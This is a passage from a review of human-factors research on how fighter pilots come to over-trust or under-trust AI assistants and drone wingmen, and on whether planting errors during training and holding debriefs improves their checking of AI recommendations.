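How much trust an explanation restores depends on the reason for the error. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants ran into a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. Some partners explained that they had failed to detect the threat, and others that they had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining a detection error repaired participants' view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but explaining a deliberate choice repaired only their view of the partner's ability. Human and robotic partners did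 equally well, so participants in this study did not judge machines more harshly.

A collaborative combat aircraft might lead a pilot into the range of a missile battery because its sensors missed the battery, or because its planning software gave more weight to speed than to exposure. This experiment suggests the pilot would forgive the missed battery more readily. But the explanation about speed is probably more useful, because the pilot can respond by setting a limit on exposure in the next order. The amount of trust an explanation restores is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is.

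### Why restored trust is not restored calibration

In Dzindolet and colleagues' study, knowing why the aid might err made students trust it and rely on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. An explanation can evidently reassure people without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Kox notes more generally that the aim of working with an AI is not maximum trust.

The hypothetical classifier from earlier is wrong about once in 100 contacts, mostly when a contact is jamming. It illustrates how each way of restoring trust might affect a pilot. All figures are seconds lost per 100 contacts.

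| After the error, the pilot | Checks | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|
| trusts the aid fully again, perhaps after an apology | nothing | 400 |
| stays suspicious of everything | every contact | 580 |
| has heard an accurate explanation | the five jamming contacts | 185 |
| has heard a wrong explanation | five contacts that aren't jamming | about 420 |

The pilot who received the apology would score highest on a trust questionnaire, yet is as exposed to the next jamming contact as if the error had never happened. The pilot who received the accurate explanation might report only moderate trust but would lose less than half as much time. The wrong explanation is slightly worse than the apology, and it would sound just as convincing in the debriefing room.

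The table assumes that the pilot remembers the explanation, recognises jamming in flight and makes the check. Dzindolet and colleagues' result suggests that people may remember only that the error had an understandable cause, and relax. An accurate explanation may therefore not teach pilots when to check, so instructors would have to test whether pilots have learned this on new contacts.

### The debrief after a planted error

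The repair experiments mainly measured trust, and the robot usually addressed its own error. In a squadron, the instructor discusses the error with the pilot, often after the sortie, and what matters is whether the pilot accepts or rejects the next recommendation. Most advice about the debrief is therefore inferred from related evidence.

Feedback on whether the aid was right has the best support. Practice with misses helped Bahner and colleagues' students, but they also got prompt feedback, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects. The Dalhousie result suggests what may happen without feedback. So pilots should probably hear about the good advice they rejected as well as the bad advice they accepted.

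Suppose a sortie contains 20 recommendations, two of them wrong, and the pilot rejects both of those and three correct ones. If the instructor discusses only the two planted errors, the pilot may well assume that all five rejections were justified. That pilot will believe the aid is wrong 25% of the time, when it was wrong 10% of the time, and will reject more recommendations next week. Reviewing the three correct recommendations takes a few minutes and is probably the quickest way to protect against disuse, though no experiment described here has tested it.

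The evidence partly supports explaining the cause of an error to the pilot. People in the repair experiments trusted a machine more after an explanation, and explanations between runs were part of the varied practice that helped the Dutch airline pilots. Neither group's task was to accept or reject an aid's advice. An instructor who copied the Dutch pairing of runs could use the pause to ask the pilot which evidence contradicted the label, and then give the answer. The second run matters most because it shows whether the pilot has learned to recognise the conditions or has only been reassured.

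The explanation also has to be true of the real aid. Pilots know that an instructor planted the error, but the debrief can still teach them something if engineers have seen the classifier fail the same way in testing and the instructor can say how often. If a scenario designer made up the weakness because it was easy to simulate, blaming jamming would lead pilots to check the wrong contacts. The instructor should then say that the error was invented and treat the exercise as practice in cross-checking.

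Engineers retrained the Project Overwatch model between flights, so a pilot who has just learned about a weakness may hear the next morning that it is fixed. If that is true, continuing to check for it wastes time. But a bare assurance is the same sort of promise that robots make in the trust-repair experiments. Test results from the conditions in which the old model failed would give the pilot a reason to change what he or she checks.

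A good debrief should change how the pilot uses the assistant over the next few sorties, and instructors can measure this by counting how often the pilot accepts wrong recommendations and rejects right ones. If the pilot rejects more right advice without catching more errors, the training has lowered trust too far. Going by the evidence on recovery, the remedy is a run of sorties in which the assistant performs at its real accuracy and the pilot finds out each time that it was right, because reassurance alone has little effect.

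## Novice and experienced pilots

A debrief helps only if the pilot could have spotted the error, and a pilot just out of flight school may be less able to do that than one with ten years in a squadron. But the experienced pilot has seen automation work properly for most of those years and may have stopped checking it. To decide who should train with planted errors and how early, instructors need to know whether experience protects pilots against bad advice or makes them easier to mislead.

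### Three kinds of experience

"Experience" can mean flying hours, skill at the task without the aid, or time spent with the particular aid, and a pilot can have a lot of one and none of another. A pilot with 2,000 hours in fighters may read a radar picture quickly but be new to an assistant that the squadron received last month. A lieutenant who trained with the same assistant from the start may have used it daily for a year without ever identifying a contact alone.

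Under the checking rule, the pilot checks when p × d × L exceeds c. Unaided skill favours checking because it makes a check quicker (a smaller c) and more likely to expose an error (a larger d). Time with an aid that is nearly always right lowers p, the error rate the pilot expects, and so favours skipping the check. Flying hours affect the decision only through the skills and habits that pilots pick up, so more hours could make checking either more or less worthwhile.

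### Pilots who kept using a failing aid

Victor Riley studied whether people would choose to use an unreliable aid. In a simple task described in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), students sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting random movements of a marker away from its target. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 90% or 50% of the time. Only 35% of them used it under normal conditions, but 50% did under high workload, and the proportion using it did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

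The student figure is the share of the group using the aid at a given moment, while the pilot figure is the share of individuals who never gave it up. The two results therefore don't show that pilots rely on automation more stubbornly than students do. If 35% to 50% of the students were using the aid both before and after it failed, a third of the students may have been just as persistent as those pilots.

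Riley's task also required no special piloting skill, since anyone can tell a letter from a number. The pilots therefore differed from the students in their flying hours and whatever attitude to automation those hours had given them, but they had no advantage in checking the aid. At 50% reliability the aid's answers were no better than guesses, but someone who cared more about the marker could still have reason to let the aid do the sorting. The rise in use under high workload suggests that some people reasoned this way. A fighter pilot might similarly leave a poor assistant running because switching it off would mean one more job.

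Differences in temperament complicate any comparison of novices with experts. Parasuraman and Riley warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation. Gawron describes an experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave 40 students a questionnaire on their potential for complacency, then had them monitor an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students who scored above the group median did worse at both monitoring and tracking. Air forces select fighter pilots and lose some of them over time, so veterans may differ from beginners in temperament as well as experience.

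### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

A 1998 experiment by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues came closer to a real cockpit. Professional pilots who flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials, faced automation failures during simulated flights. The experiment can show whether professionals make omission and commission errors, but not which kind of experience helps or hurts, because these pilots had flying hours, unaided skill and long familiarity with similar automation all at once.

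Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which pilots readily made commission errors. The engine-monitoring system falsely reported a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Afterwards, they answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

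Shutting down an engine needlessly is much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire, so acting on the message was defensible, and it would be the right choice for a pilot with no time to look further. But these pilots had five other indicators and had stated their own rule for using them, so ignorance can't explain what they did. Pilots could likewise do very well on a squadron's written exam about an AI assistant and still fire on a target it had mislabeled.

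The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. When asked how they had reached a decision, they described the signs they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. Some of the Berlin students made a similar mistake when they recalled a low nitrogen flow as normal. A pilot who insists in a debrief that the radar agreed with the label may sincerely believe it and be wrong, so the instructor should replay the recording before asking why the pilot accepted the label.

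The researchers had tried to reduce errors by making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. A later analysis of the same data found that pilots who already felt accountable, whatever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots check, or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as responsible. Either way, an order making the pilot responsible for the final decision, as in the Project Overwatch flight, probably doesn't produce much checking by itself.

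In another study that Aviation Today mentions, the equipment made more difference than accountability did. Seventy-five per cent of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional paper checklist. The two groups were presumably similarly skilled, so something in the automated version evidently stopped people from using their skill.

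### What the students could do without the aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, supports that point more precisely because some of its participants worked without an aid. It describes 80 undergraduates who flew eight short simulated flights after two five-minute practice runs. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The monitor failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the monitor could fail and that the gauges never did.

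| Of six events of each type | With the automated monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the monitor was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 | not applicable |

The students without the monitor noticed almost every event after ten minutes of practice. Those with the monitor missed about two in five of the events it did not announce. They also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Both groups had enough skill to do the task unaided, but the students with the monitor often did not use that skill.

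On average, the students thought the monitor's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so their errors did not come from overestimating its accuracy either. They expected three times as many wrong instructions as there were, and still obeyed most of the wrong ones. This counts against any syllabus that works only by raising the pilot's estimate of the error rate, since these students' estimate was already too high and protected them poorly.

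Like the Berlin students, they still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the students without it.

Nearly all the professional pilots responded to the false engine fire message, while the students followed wrong instructions at a lower rate. This doesn't show that professionals are more gullible than students, because nobody gave both groups the same task. The pilots faced one alarming message about a fire, and the students faced six routine ones.

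### Two people, the same errors

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation did not report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). In a study published in 2001, Mosier's group found that professional crews also made both kinds of error.

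If two observers each missed 41% of unannounced events, as Skitka's aided students did, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time. Crews did no better than individuals, which suggests that their members were relying on the same aid instead of checking separately. Aviation Today reports another explanation from Skitka's team, that people put in less effort when they share a task, and that sharing it with a computer can have the same effect.

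Most fighters have one seat, so the pilot's nearest equivalent to a second crew member is a wingman or a ground controller. If the same AI software labels a contact on all their displays, their agreement is almost no further evidence that the label is right. An exercise could plant the same wrong label on every display in the formation, so that the pilots have to ask one another what their own radars show instead of what the assistant told them.

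### Experience with one reliable system

Time with a particular aid is the easiest kind of experience for an air force to count, and the evidence is that people monitor an aid less well as they spend more time with it. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The studies varied the system's reliability and the difficulty of monitoring it, and tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistically high reliability severely impaired monitoring. People trusted the more reliable systems more, and their monitoring declined further as they gained experience with the system.

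Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found that people did worse at the more cognitively demanding monitoring, and that their performance on it kept falling as they gained experience. People who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall. Comparing a label with a radar track is more demanding than noticing that a needle has entered a red zone, so pilots may lose the habit of checking labels faster than the habit of scanning gauges.

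In these studies, experience means three sessions. A squadron pilot will spend hundreds of hours with an assistant, and three sessions can't show whether checking keeps falling, levels off or recovers. The direction of the change is not settled even over short periods, because the data behind the sampling model described earlier showed monitoring improving with time. However, those data came from a different task, and Bailey and Scerbo's rare single failure is closer to what a pilot would meet with a good assistant.

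### Whether experts need failure training less or more

The results above suggest that pilots need unaided skill to catch the AI's errors, and that skill alone isn't enough. A person who can't read the radar gains nothing from looking at it, but Skitka's students, the engine-fire pilots and the Berlin students all had the skill they needed, and many of them still accepted wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also concluded that both experts and novices are subject to these errors. These findings weaken the case for giving experts less of this training, which assumes that a veteran who can judge independently whether a contact behaves like a fighter will notice when a label doesn't fit.

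The opposite argument, that experts need more failure training, depends on how long they have used the aid, and Bailey and Scerbo's results are its best support. It does not apply to a veteran who is new to an assistant and has not yet seen the long run of correct recommendations that reduces checking, though years with other reliable systems may have left that pilot generally willing to believe what the cockpit displays.

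The belief model can combine the two arguments. The table uses the earlier medium-importance label, where acting on an error loses 400 seconds, and a pilot who initially expects a 5% error rate. The skill figures are invented.

| Pilot | Time to check | Errors a check exposes | Checking pays above an error rate of | Correct recommendations until checking stops paying | Added by each planted failure |
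|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little unaided skill | 5 seconds | 30% | 4.2% | 4 | 24 |
| Ordinary skill | 5 seconds | 80% | 1.6% | 44 | 64 |
| Expert | 2 seconds | 95% | 0.5% | 170 | 190 |

A more skilled pilot takes longer to stop checking, but still stops after a long enough run of good advice. At 20 such labels a sortie, the expert would stop after nine sorties. In the last column, a planted failure leads the expert to check 190 more recommendations. It leads the pilot with little skill to check 24 more, and those checks would miss most errors anyway. Failure injection therefore seems to help most with people who can already do the job alone, rather than with beginners.

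The same figures suggest scheduling refreshers by how many recommendations a pilot has accepted since last seeing the assistant fail, rather than by rank or total flying hours. A squadron commander who flies little with the assistant may not need one as soon as a junior pilot who uses it every day.

The model assumes that people weigh the time and effort each check takes, but the results from Skitka's students suggest that they often don't. Recent research on AI advice can't yet settle the question either, because almost all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers.

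### Pilots who learn with the assistant

Every professional in these studies learned to fly before the aid studied was common. The fighter pilots who have commanded simulated CCAs were experienced too. A pilot who starts training in 2030 may have an AI assistant from the first tactical sortie and may use it every day without acquiring the skill in the middle row of the table.

MITRE (2021) reprints an old list of research questions about cockpit automation, including how pilots "lacking long experience of pre-automatic equipment" will keep their manual skill with only occasional practice. The list evidently dates from when larger crews were normal, because it also includes the question of whether cutting the crew to three or even two is a disadvantage. The question of manual skill was still open when Bender et al. (2025) urged designers and trainers to consider the characteristics of future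 pilots, since generations may differ in how they adopt and rely on technology and in the training they receive.

Airlines have already faced a similar problem. Their pilots now spend much of a flight evaluating a computed solution and deciding whether to let it continue, according to Flight Safety Foundation, which calls for training in managing automation as well as traditional flying skills. Pilots commenting there complained of declining experience, less hand flying and colleagues who do not check the automation against raw data. These are opinions, and older members of any profession tend to think younger ones less thorough.

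Some experimental evidence supports the concern about skill. Inside Science describes an experiment in which Steve Casner's team at NASA had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a 747 simulator. The researchers turned off parts of the automation, introduced failures, and asked the pilots every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but the thinking that manual flying requires was more vulnerable. Deciding whether a contact is hostile is almost entirely thinking, so that skill probably fades too. Casner's pilots had once learned the skills they were losing and could presumably regain them with practice, but a pilot who never learned them would have to start from the beginning.

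For some outputs, even the best-trained pilot may have no unaided skill to fall back on. The Project Overwatch model identified ambiguous emitters, which a person looking at the same signals presumably could not identify with confidence. The Flight Safety Foundation similarly observes that the Boeing 787's flight management system computes solutions far more accurately than a human can. Because the pilot can't redo the assistant's work in such cases, the useful skill is knowing which other source to check the answer against, such as the contact's speed or a controller's picture. Instructors can teach that to a beginner as easily as to a veteran.

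### Before, during or after unaided training

Instructors could plant errors before pilots have learned to do the task alone, while they are learning it, or afterwards. None of the studies described here compares these options, in military pilots or anyone else. In the Berlin experiments, students always learned to repair faults by hand before they worked with the aid. All the evidence that planted failures help therefore comes from people who could already do the task unaided, and the benefit may not extend to people who can't.

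Showing pilots the assistant's failures first would keep them from ever expecting it to be faultless. But a beginner who sees a wrong label and can't tell why it is wrong learns only that labels can be wrong. If beginners then reject good advice, they have to rely on their own judgement, which is worse.

Mixing the two would mean alternating sorties with and without the assistant, and planting errors in some of the aided ones. A pilot who identified contacts alone on Monday could use that experience to judge the assistant's labels on Tuesday. Aviation Today argued that pilots who switch off the automation to practice their flying are probably also better at monitoring it, though it offered no data. The drawback is simulator time, because a beginner still struggling to fly the aircraft has little attention left for questioning its software.

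Introducing failures only after unaided training follows the Berlin order and the arithmetic in the table. But a long gap between the two is risky, because a pilot who flies for months with a reliable assistant before anyone plants an error will have had the same kind of experience as Bailey and Scerbo's participants. A reasonable default would be to have pilots pass an unaided test on each task before using the assistant for it, plant errors in the first weeks of use, and repeat them at intervals. Instructors may resist withholding the assistant for part of the course if the squadron wants pilots who can command CCAs as soon as they arrive.

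An air force could test the alternatives with the routine-check experiment described earlier, giving successive training classes different orders. At about 80 pilots per group, testing three orders would take about 240 new pilots. Testing only the mixed order and the Berlin order, the two a syllabus designer is most likely to choose between, would take about 160.

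## Studies with fighter pilots and combat autonomy

Experiments with military pilots and combat software have been much smaller than the trials proposed above. One tested nine pilots, another 13, and a third 14 pilots alongside 14 novices. They still provide evidence that the student experiments can't, because many participants had flown in fighter squadrons and worked in aircraft or realistic simulators. The most important question for failure injection is whether the pilots in each experiment practised with an aid that made mistakes and were later tested on which advice they accepted.

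### Trust in a formation with one faulty aircraft

When one part of a system fails, people may also lose trust in the parts that still work, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. This would be a serious problem for a pilot with several CCAs, who would lose most of their benefit if he or she stopped trusting all of them after one failed. Earlier research on the effect used laboratory tasks. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues tested whether it would appear among fighter pilots doing a realistic job.

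Thirteen experienced US fighter pilots, some of them retired, each supervised four CCAs in six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In two scenarios all four aircraft flew properly. In each of the other four, one CCA lagged behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. The pilots had to report odd behaviour, and if they did not report the lag within 20 seconds, an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one CCA to strike a ground target. The researchers recorded that choice and asked about trust and workload.

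Each pilot therefore observed a CCA 24 times. Four observations were of a faulty aircraft, 12 were of a sound aircraft flying beside a faulty one, and eight were of an aircraft in a fault-free formation. If distrust spread, the pilots would trust the sound aircraft beside a faulty one less than those in fault-free formations, but the researchers found no significant difference. The faulty aircraft raised the pilots' workload, and pilots who trusted the CCAs more reported lower workload.

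The researchers also gave some formations two types of CCA, with different names and suggested capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots keep their judgements separate. It made no significant difference, which surprised Lyons. He thought the scenario might have given pilots too little reason to care about the types.

A study of 13 people can easily miss a moderate effect. It has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the average drop is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the pilots' individual drops. Lyons warned against relying on a single small study. The result makes a large spread of distrust among experienced pilots unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one.

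Judging each aircraft only on its own record is right only if the aircraft fail independently, and CCAs of one type presumably run the same software. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 5% chance that the formation software has a bug, and that each aircraft lags on 20% of sorties with the bug and 2% without it. Before take-off, the pilot should expect any one aircraft to lag about 3% of the time. After seeing one of the four lag while the others hold position, the pilot should put the chance of a bug at 22% and expect the other three to lag about 6% of the time. It would then be sensible to trust those three somewhat less, and a pilot who didn't could miss a sign of a fleet-wide fault. A syllabus should probably include both a fault in one airframe and a fault that all four share.

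Choosing an aircraft for the strike is a kind of reliance, but the pilot loses nothing by avoiding the faulty CCA when three others can do the job. The pilots also received no recommendations that might have been wrong. The six scenarios formed one session, without a training phase followed by a test.

### Wrong target scores in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the case of the mislabelled contact. People decided which radar contacts to attack with the help of scores that were often wrong. CAE USA, the training company that employs Scielzo and Lin, paid for the work.

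The 28 participants flew missions against enemy air defences in an F-16 training simulator while directing four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five contacts, each either a real target or a decoy. For each contact, the tablet showed a confidence score that combined the CCAs' sensor readings. Under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could open each CCA's readings to check the score, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right. In two of the four missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them.

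Every participant flew four missions, in one of four orders. The scores were right for all five contacts in one mission and wrong for all five in another. In a third mission the first three were wrong and the last two right, and in the fourth the first three were right and the last two wrong. The paper's design table describes two of the missions differently, but in either version about half of the 20 scores were wrong.

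Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet throughout each mission. The average was 3.82 in the two missions that began with correct scores and 2.37 in the two that began with wrong ones. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more contacts correctly in the missions that began with correct scores. Their trust ratings during the mission did not significantly predict performance. A questionnaire after each mission was a somewhat better predictor, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in how often participants followed the recommendations.

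These results show that people rightly lowered both trust and reliance when the scores were bad, but not whether they lowered reliance by the right amount. Scielzo and Lin could have calculated over-reliance from the mission with only wrong scores and under-reliance from the one with only right scores. But they averaged each of these missions with a mixed one, so readers can't calculate either rate. Identification was worse when the scores were bad, so participants can't have caught all the wrong scores, even though the tablet had the data for checking them.

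Trust depended mainly on how a mission began. When the scores changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right partway through, participants' average trust did not change significantly, and trust seemed to reset with each new mission. If reliance follows the same pattern, a planted error late in a good sortie may teach less than an early one, and little of the lesson may carry over to the next sortie. But three of the five contacts in each mixed mission came before the change, so an average over the whole mission would give the early scores more weight. Trust ratings may also recover while checking habits persist, as happened among the Berlin students.

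The four mission orders could have served as a test of failure training. Some participants started with the mission in which every score was wrong, and others flew it last, after seeing wrong scores in two earlier missions. If that experience carries over, the second group should have accepted fewer wrong scores in that mission. Scielzo and Lin do not report this comparison, and with about seven people in each order, it could have shown only a very large difference.

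The 14 pilots had flown about 1,600 hours on average, mostly in fighters, though some had flown trainers or the Apache attack helicopter. Before the missions, they reported more willingness to trust technology than the novices did (3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point scale). This is weak evidence against the worry that experienced pilots will reject an assistant because they are confident in themselves. The pilots were 17 years older on average, so the difference may be due more to age than to flying, and people who volunteer for a study of CCAs may like them more than their colleagues do.

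### Trust measurements in live dogfights

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made trust an explicit aim of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), its programme on AI for dogfighting. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) describes the programme's early contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight companies fought one another in simulation and one then decisively beat a skilled human pilot. ACE also had to find out what a person on board would do while the software flew.

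University of Iowa researchers studied this in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out, so the pilot under study could experience the manoeuvres as if the software were flying. Sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses. DARPA was also interested in where the pilot's head pointed and in an equivalent of "miles per disengagement", a measure of how far a self-driving car travels before the driver takes over.

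*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine short combat scenarios in live flight. An autonomous agent flew the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot watched it and did a separate task as mission manager. The researchers tested three signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: whether the pilot switched the autonomy off, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They validated these against ordinary trust questionnaires.

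Each sign is ambiguous without knowing how well the software was flying. A pilot who rarely looks at the autonomy may trust it, or may be too busy to look. Taking back control may be sound judgement if the software is about to lose the fight, but disuse if it is about to win. Highland and colleagues left sorting the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust to later work. Training with injected failures needs that step, because an instructor has to know whether more checking is an improvement.

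The company SoarTech, which led the first phase of ACE's trust research, proposed a way to do the sorting. In slides by Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, the method uses three numbers, which come from earlier work by Okamura and Yamada. Let M be the pilot's chance of success flying by hand, S the software's chance of success, and T the pilot's estimate of S. Then

overtrust: T > M > S

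undertrust: T < M < S.

For example, a pilot who would win 60% of fights by hand and believes the software would win 70% will hand over control. If the software would actually win 50%, that is overtrust. If it would win 65%, the pilot's estimate is still too high, but handing over is the right choice, so the SoarTech method counts no error. Lee and See would still call this pilot miscalibrated. The SoarTech method has an advantage for scoring training because it records only mistakes that change what the pilot does. However, it does not account for whether the pilot keeps checking the software, and a pilot who hands over control should still watch for times when the software is about to lose.

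S is hard to estimate. SoarTech tried showing pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that the estimate was difficult to compute and had to be reliable to be useful. Pilots found it useful to see an indicator of whether the aircraft was attacking, neutral or defending, though some wanted it only when they were defending. Taylor also noted that a display that calibrates trust must sometimes prompt its user to trust the system less. In a simulator S should be easier to estimate, because engineers can let the software fly the same fight a thousand times and count its wins.

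In the best-known ACE flights, an AI agent flew the X-62A, with a safety pilot aboard, against a crewed F-16. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials called the results impressive but withheld the win–loss ratio on national security grounds. Without that ratio, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the safety pilots trusted the agent too much, even if they know how much the pilots trusted it. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) described comparing pilots' trust with the software's capabilities as the next step.

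In a later study from Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which phases of a dogfight raise or lower the pilot's workload while software flies, and whether factors such as the distance between the aircraft affect it. An instructor could use this information to plant errors first in quiet phases, when the pilot has attention to spare for a check, and later in busy ones.

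Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system intended to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. DARPA partly funded it under ACE. Participants did non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without the system, during live combat manoeuvres in which autonomous agents were simulated to be in control of the aircraft. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, trust and performance on the tasks. With the system, performance and trust increased and workload fell.

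This result is encouraging for cockpit design but is only weak evidence about reliance. Higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the software too little. The attention system is itself automated, so pilots may come to check the autonomy only when prompted, and could then miss errors the system does not flag. The study compared cockpits with and without the system and did not test what pilots had learned from earlier errors. A follow-up could switch the system off after several flights and test whether the pilots kept checking the autonomy.

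None of the ACE publications described here follows the same pilots for long. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) draws on more than 200 hours of flight tests between 2021 and 2023 to examine how people working with the aircraft gained and lost trust over time. Flight testers expect faults and look for them, so their trust probably changes differently from a squadron pilot's. But a squadron that recorded its pilots' decisions as well as their trust ratings over a similar period could find out whether pilots check the AI's recommendations less as correct ones accumulate.

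### A 45-minute course in judging a drone's proposals

In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (2026), Hurault, Jarry and colleagues at the French air force academy in Salon-de-Provence trained people and tested them later. Their 40 volunteers were "military aircrew members" with an average age of just under 24 and some experience of flight simulation. Hurault and colleagues do not describe them as fighter pilots, and people of that age are usually at the start of a flying career.

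The participants flew a 15-minute low-level route in a virtual-reality fighter cockpit. Every 90 seconds, ten times in all, the display showed a picture of a target and a reference object, with a statement about where one was relative to the other. The researchers presented these as proposals from drones flying with the fighter. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether each statement was correct. Half of the statements were wrong.

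After the first flight, 18 of the 40 spent about 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 more statements, half of them wrong as before. After each answer, the screen showed for five seconds whether they had been right, with a compass to clarify the geometry. The other 22 did no exercise between flights. Everyone flew again 24 hours later, without feedback.

| | First flight | 24 hours later |
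|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements, trained group | 48% | 25% |
| Wrong judgements, untrained group | 51% | 43% |
| Average response time, trained group | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Average response time, untrained group | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

The course's benefit on the second flight was about 18 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true benefit of roughly 9 to 27 points. The benefit carried over from a desk to a cockpit where the participants were also flying, and it lasted overnight. Perceived workload fell equally in both groups.

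Both groups began at about the level of guessing, which would be wrong 50% of the time. The course taught them how to make the check. In terms of the checking rule, it raised d, the chance that a check exposes an error, and reduced c, the time the check takes. It gave no information about p, because the participants already knew that any statement might be wrong and had to judge every one. A pilot whose assistant is right 95% of the time has a different difficulty, remembering to check.

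The course might even do harm if the assistant is usually right. Hurault and colleagues report a single error rate that combines accepting incorrect statements with rejecting correct ones. If the trained participants made both mistakes at the same rate, they accepted 75% of the correct statements and 25% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, if a drone made 100 proposals and 90 were right, they would accept 67.5 right ones and reject 7.5 wrong ones, making 75 good decisions. Someone who accepted every proposal would make 90. Of the 30 proposals the trained participants would reject, only 7.5 would be wrong.

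Overruling the drone may still be worthwhile when it proposes a strike. The trained participants would accept 7.5 fewer wrong proposals and reject 22.5 more right ones, which is better overall if striking the wrong target is more than three times as bad as passing up a right one. For routine proposals, they would do better to follow the drone. Before overruling an assistant, a pilot needs to know how good both the assistant and his or her own check are.

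None of these studies injected errors into training with a mostly reliable aid and then measured reliance later. Hurault and colleagues came closest, because their participants practised on wrong proposals, learned the truth after each one and faced new proposals a day later. But the participants never worked with an aid that was usually right, and the researchers did not distinguish between accepting wrong proposals and rejecting right ones. The untrained group also had no alternative practice, so the course might have worked as well with fewer wrong proposals. Two of the other experiments exposed people to errors within a single session, and the ACE experiments measured or guided pilots' attention.

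### How many pilots a test needs

The Berlin students offer the most direct estimate of what such training could achieve. About 20% of those who had not met an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, against about 5% of those who had. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the same is true of fighter pilots and gives each pilot one wrong recommendation. The number needed in each group is approximately

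n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of untrained and trained pilots who accept the wrong recommendation. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to one in 20, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.05, the sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.0475 = 0.2075, the square of the difference is 0.0225, and n is 73. The exact counts, nine and two of 44, give 64, and a stricter version of the statistical test gives about 88. So the test needs about 130 to 180 pilots in total.

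The Berlin estimate may be too optimistic, because small experiments that find a large difference often exaggerate it. The table shows how the number changes with the rates.

| Untrained pilots who accept the error | Trained pilots who accept it | Pilots needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 197 |
| 20% | 5% | 73 |
| 40% | 20% | 79 |
| 85% | 50% | 25 |

If training only halves the 20%, the study needs almost 400 pilots. Planting more convincing errors, like those in the last row, could reduce that number. Hooey and colleagues found that pilots missed 85% of plausible but inappropriate instructions sent by text alone, and about half when they also heard them by voice. Because pilots miss such errors so often, 50 pilots in total could be enough to show whether training helps as much as adding voice did. But the result would apply only to very persuasive errors, and training may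 help more or less with ordinary ones.

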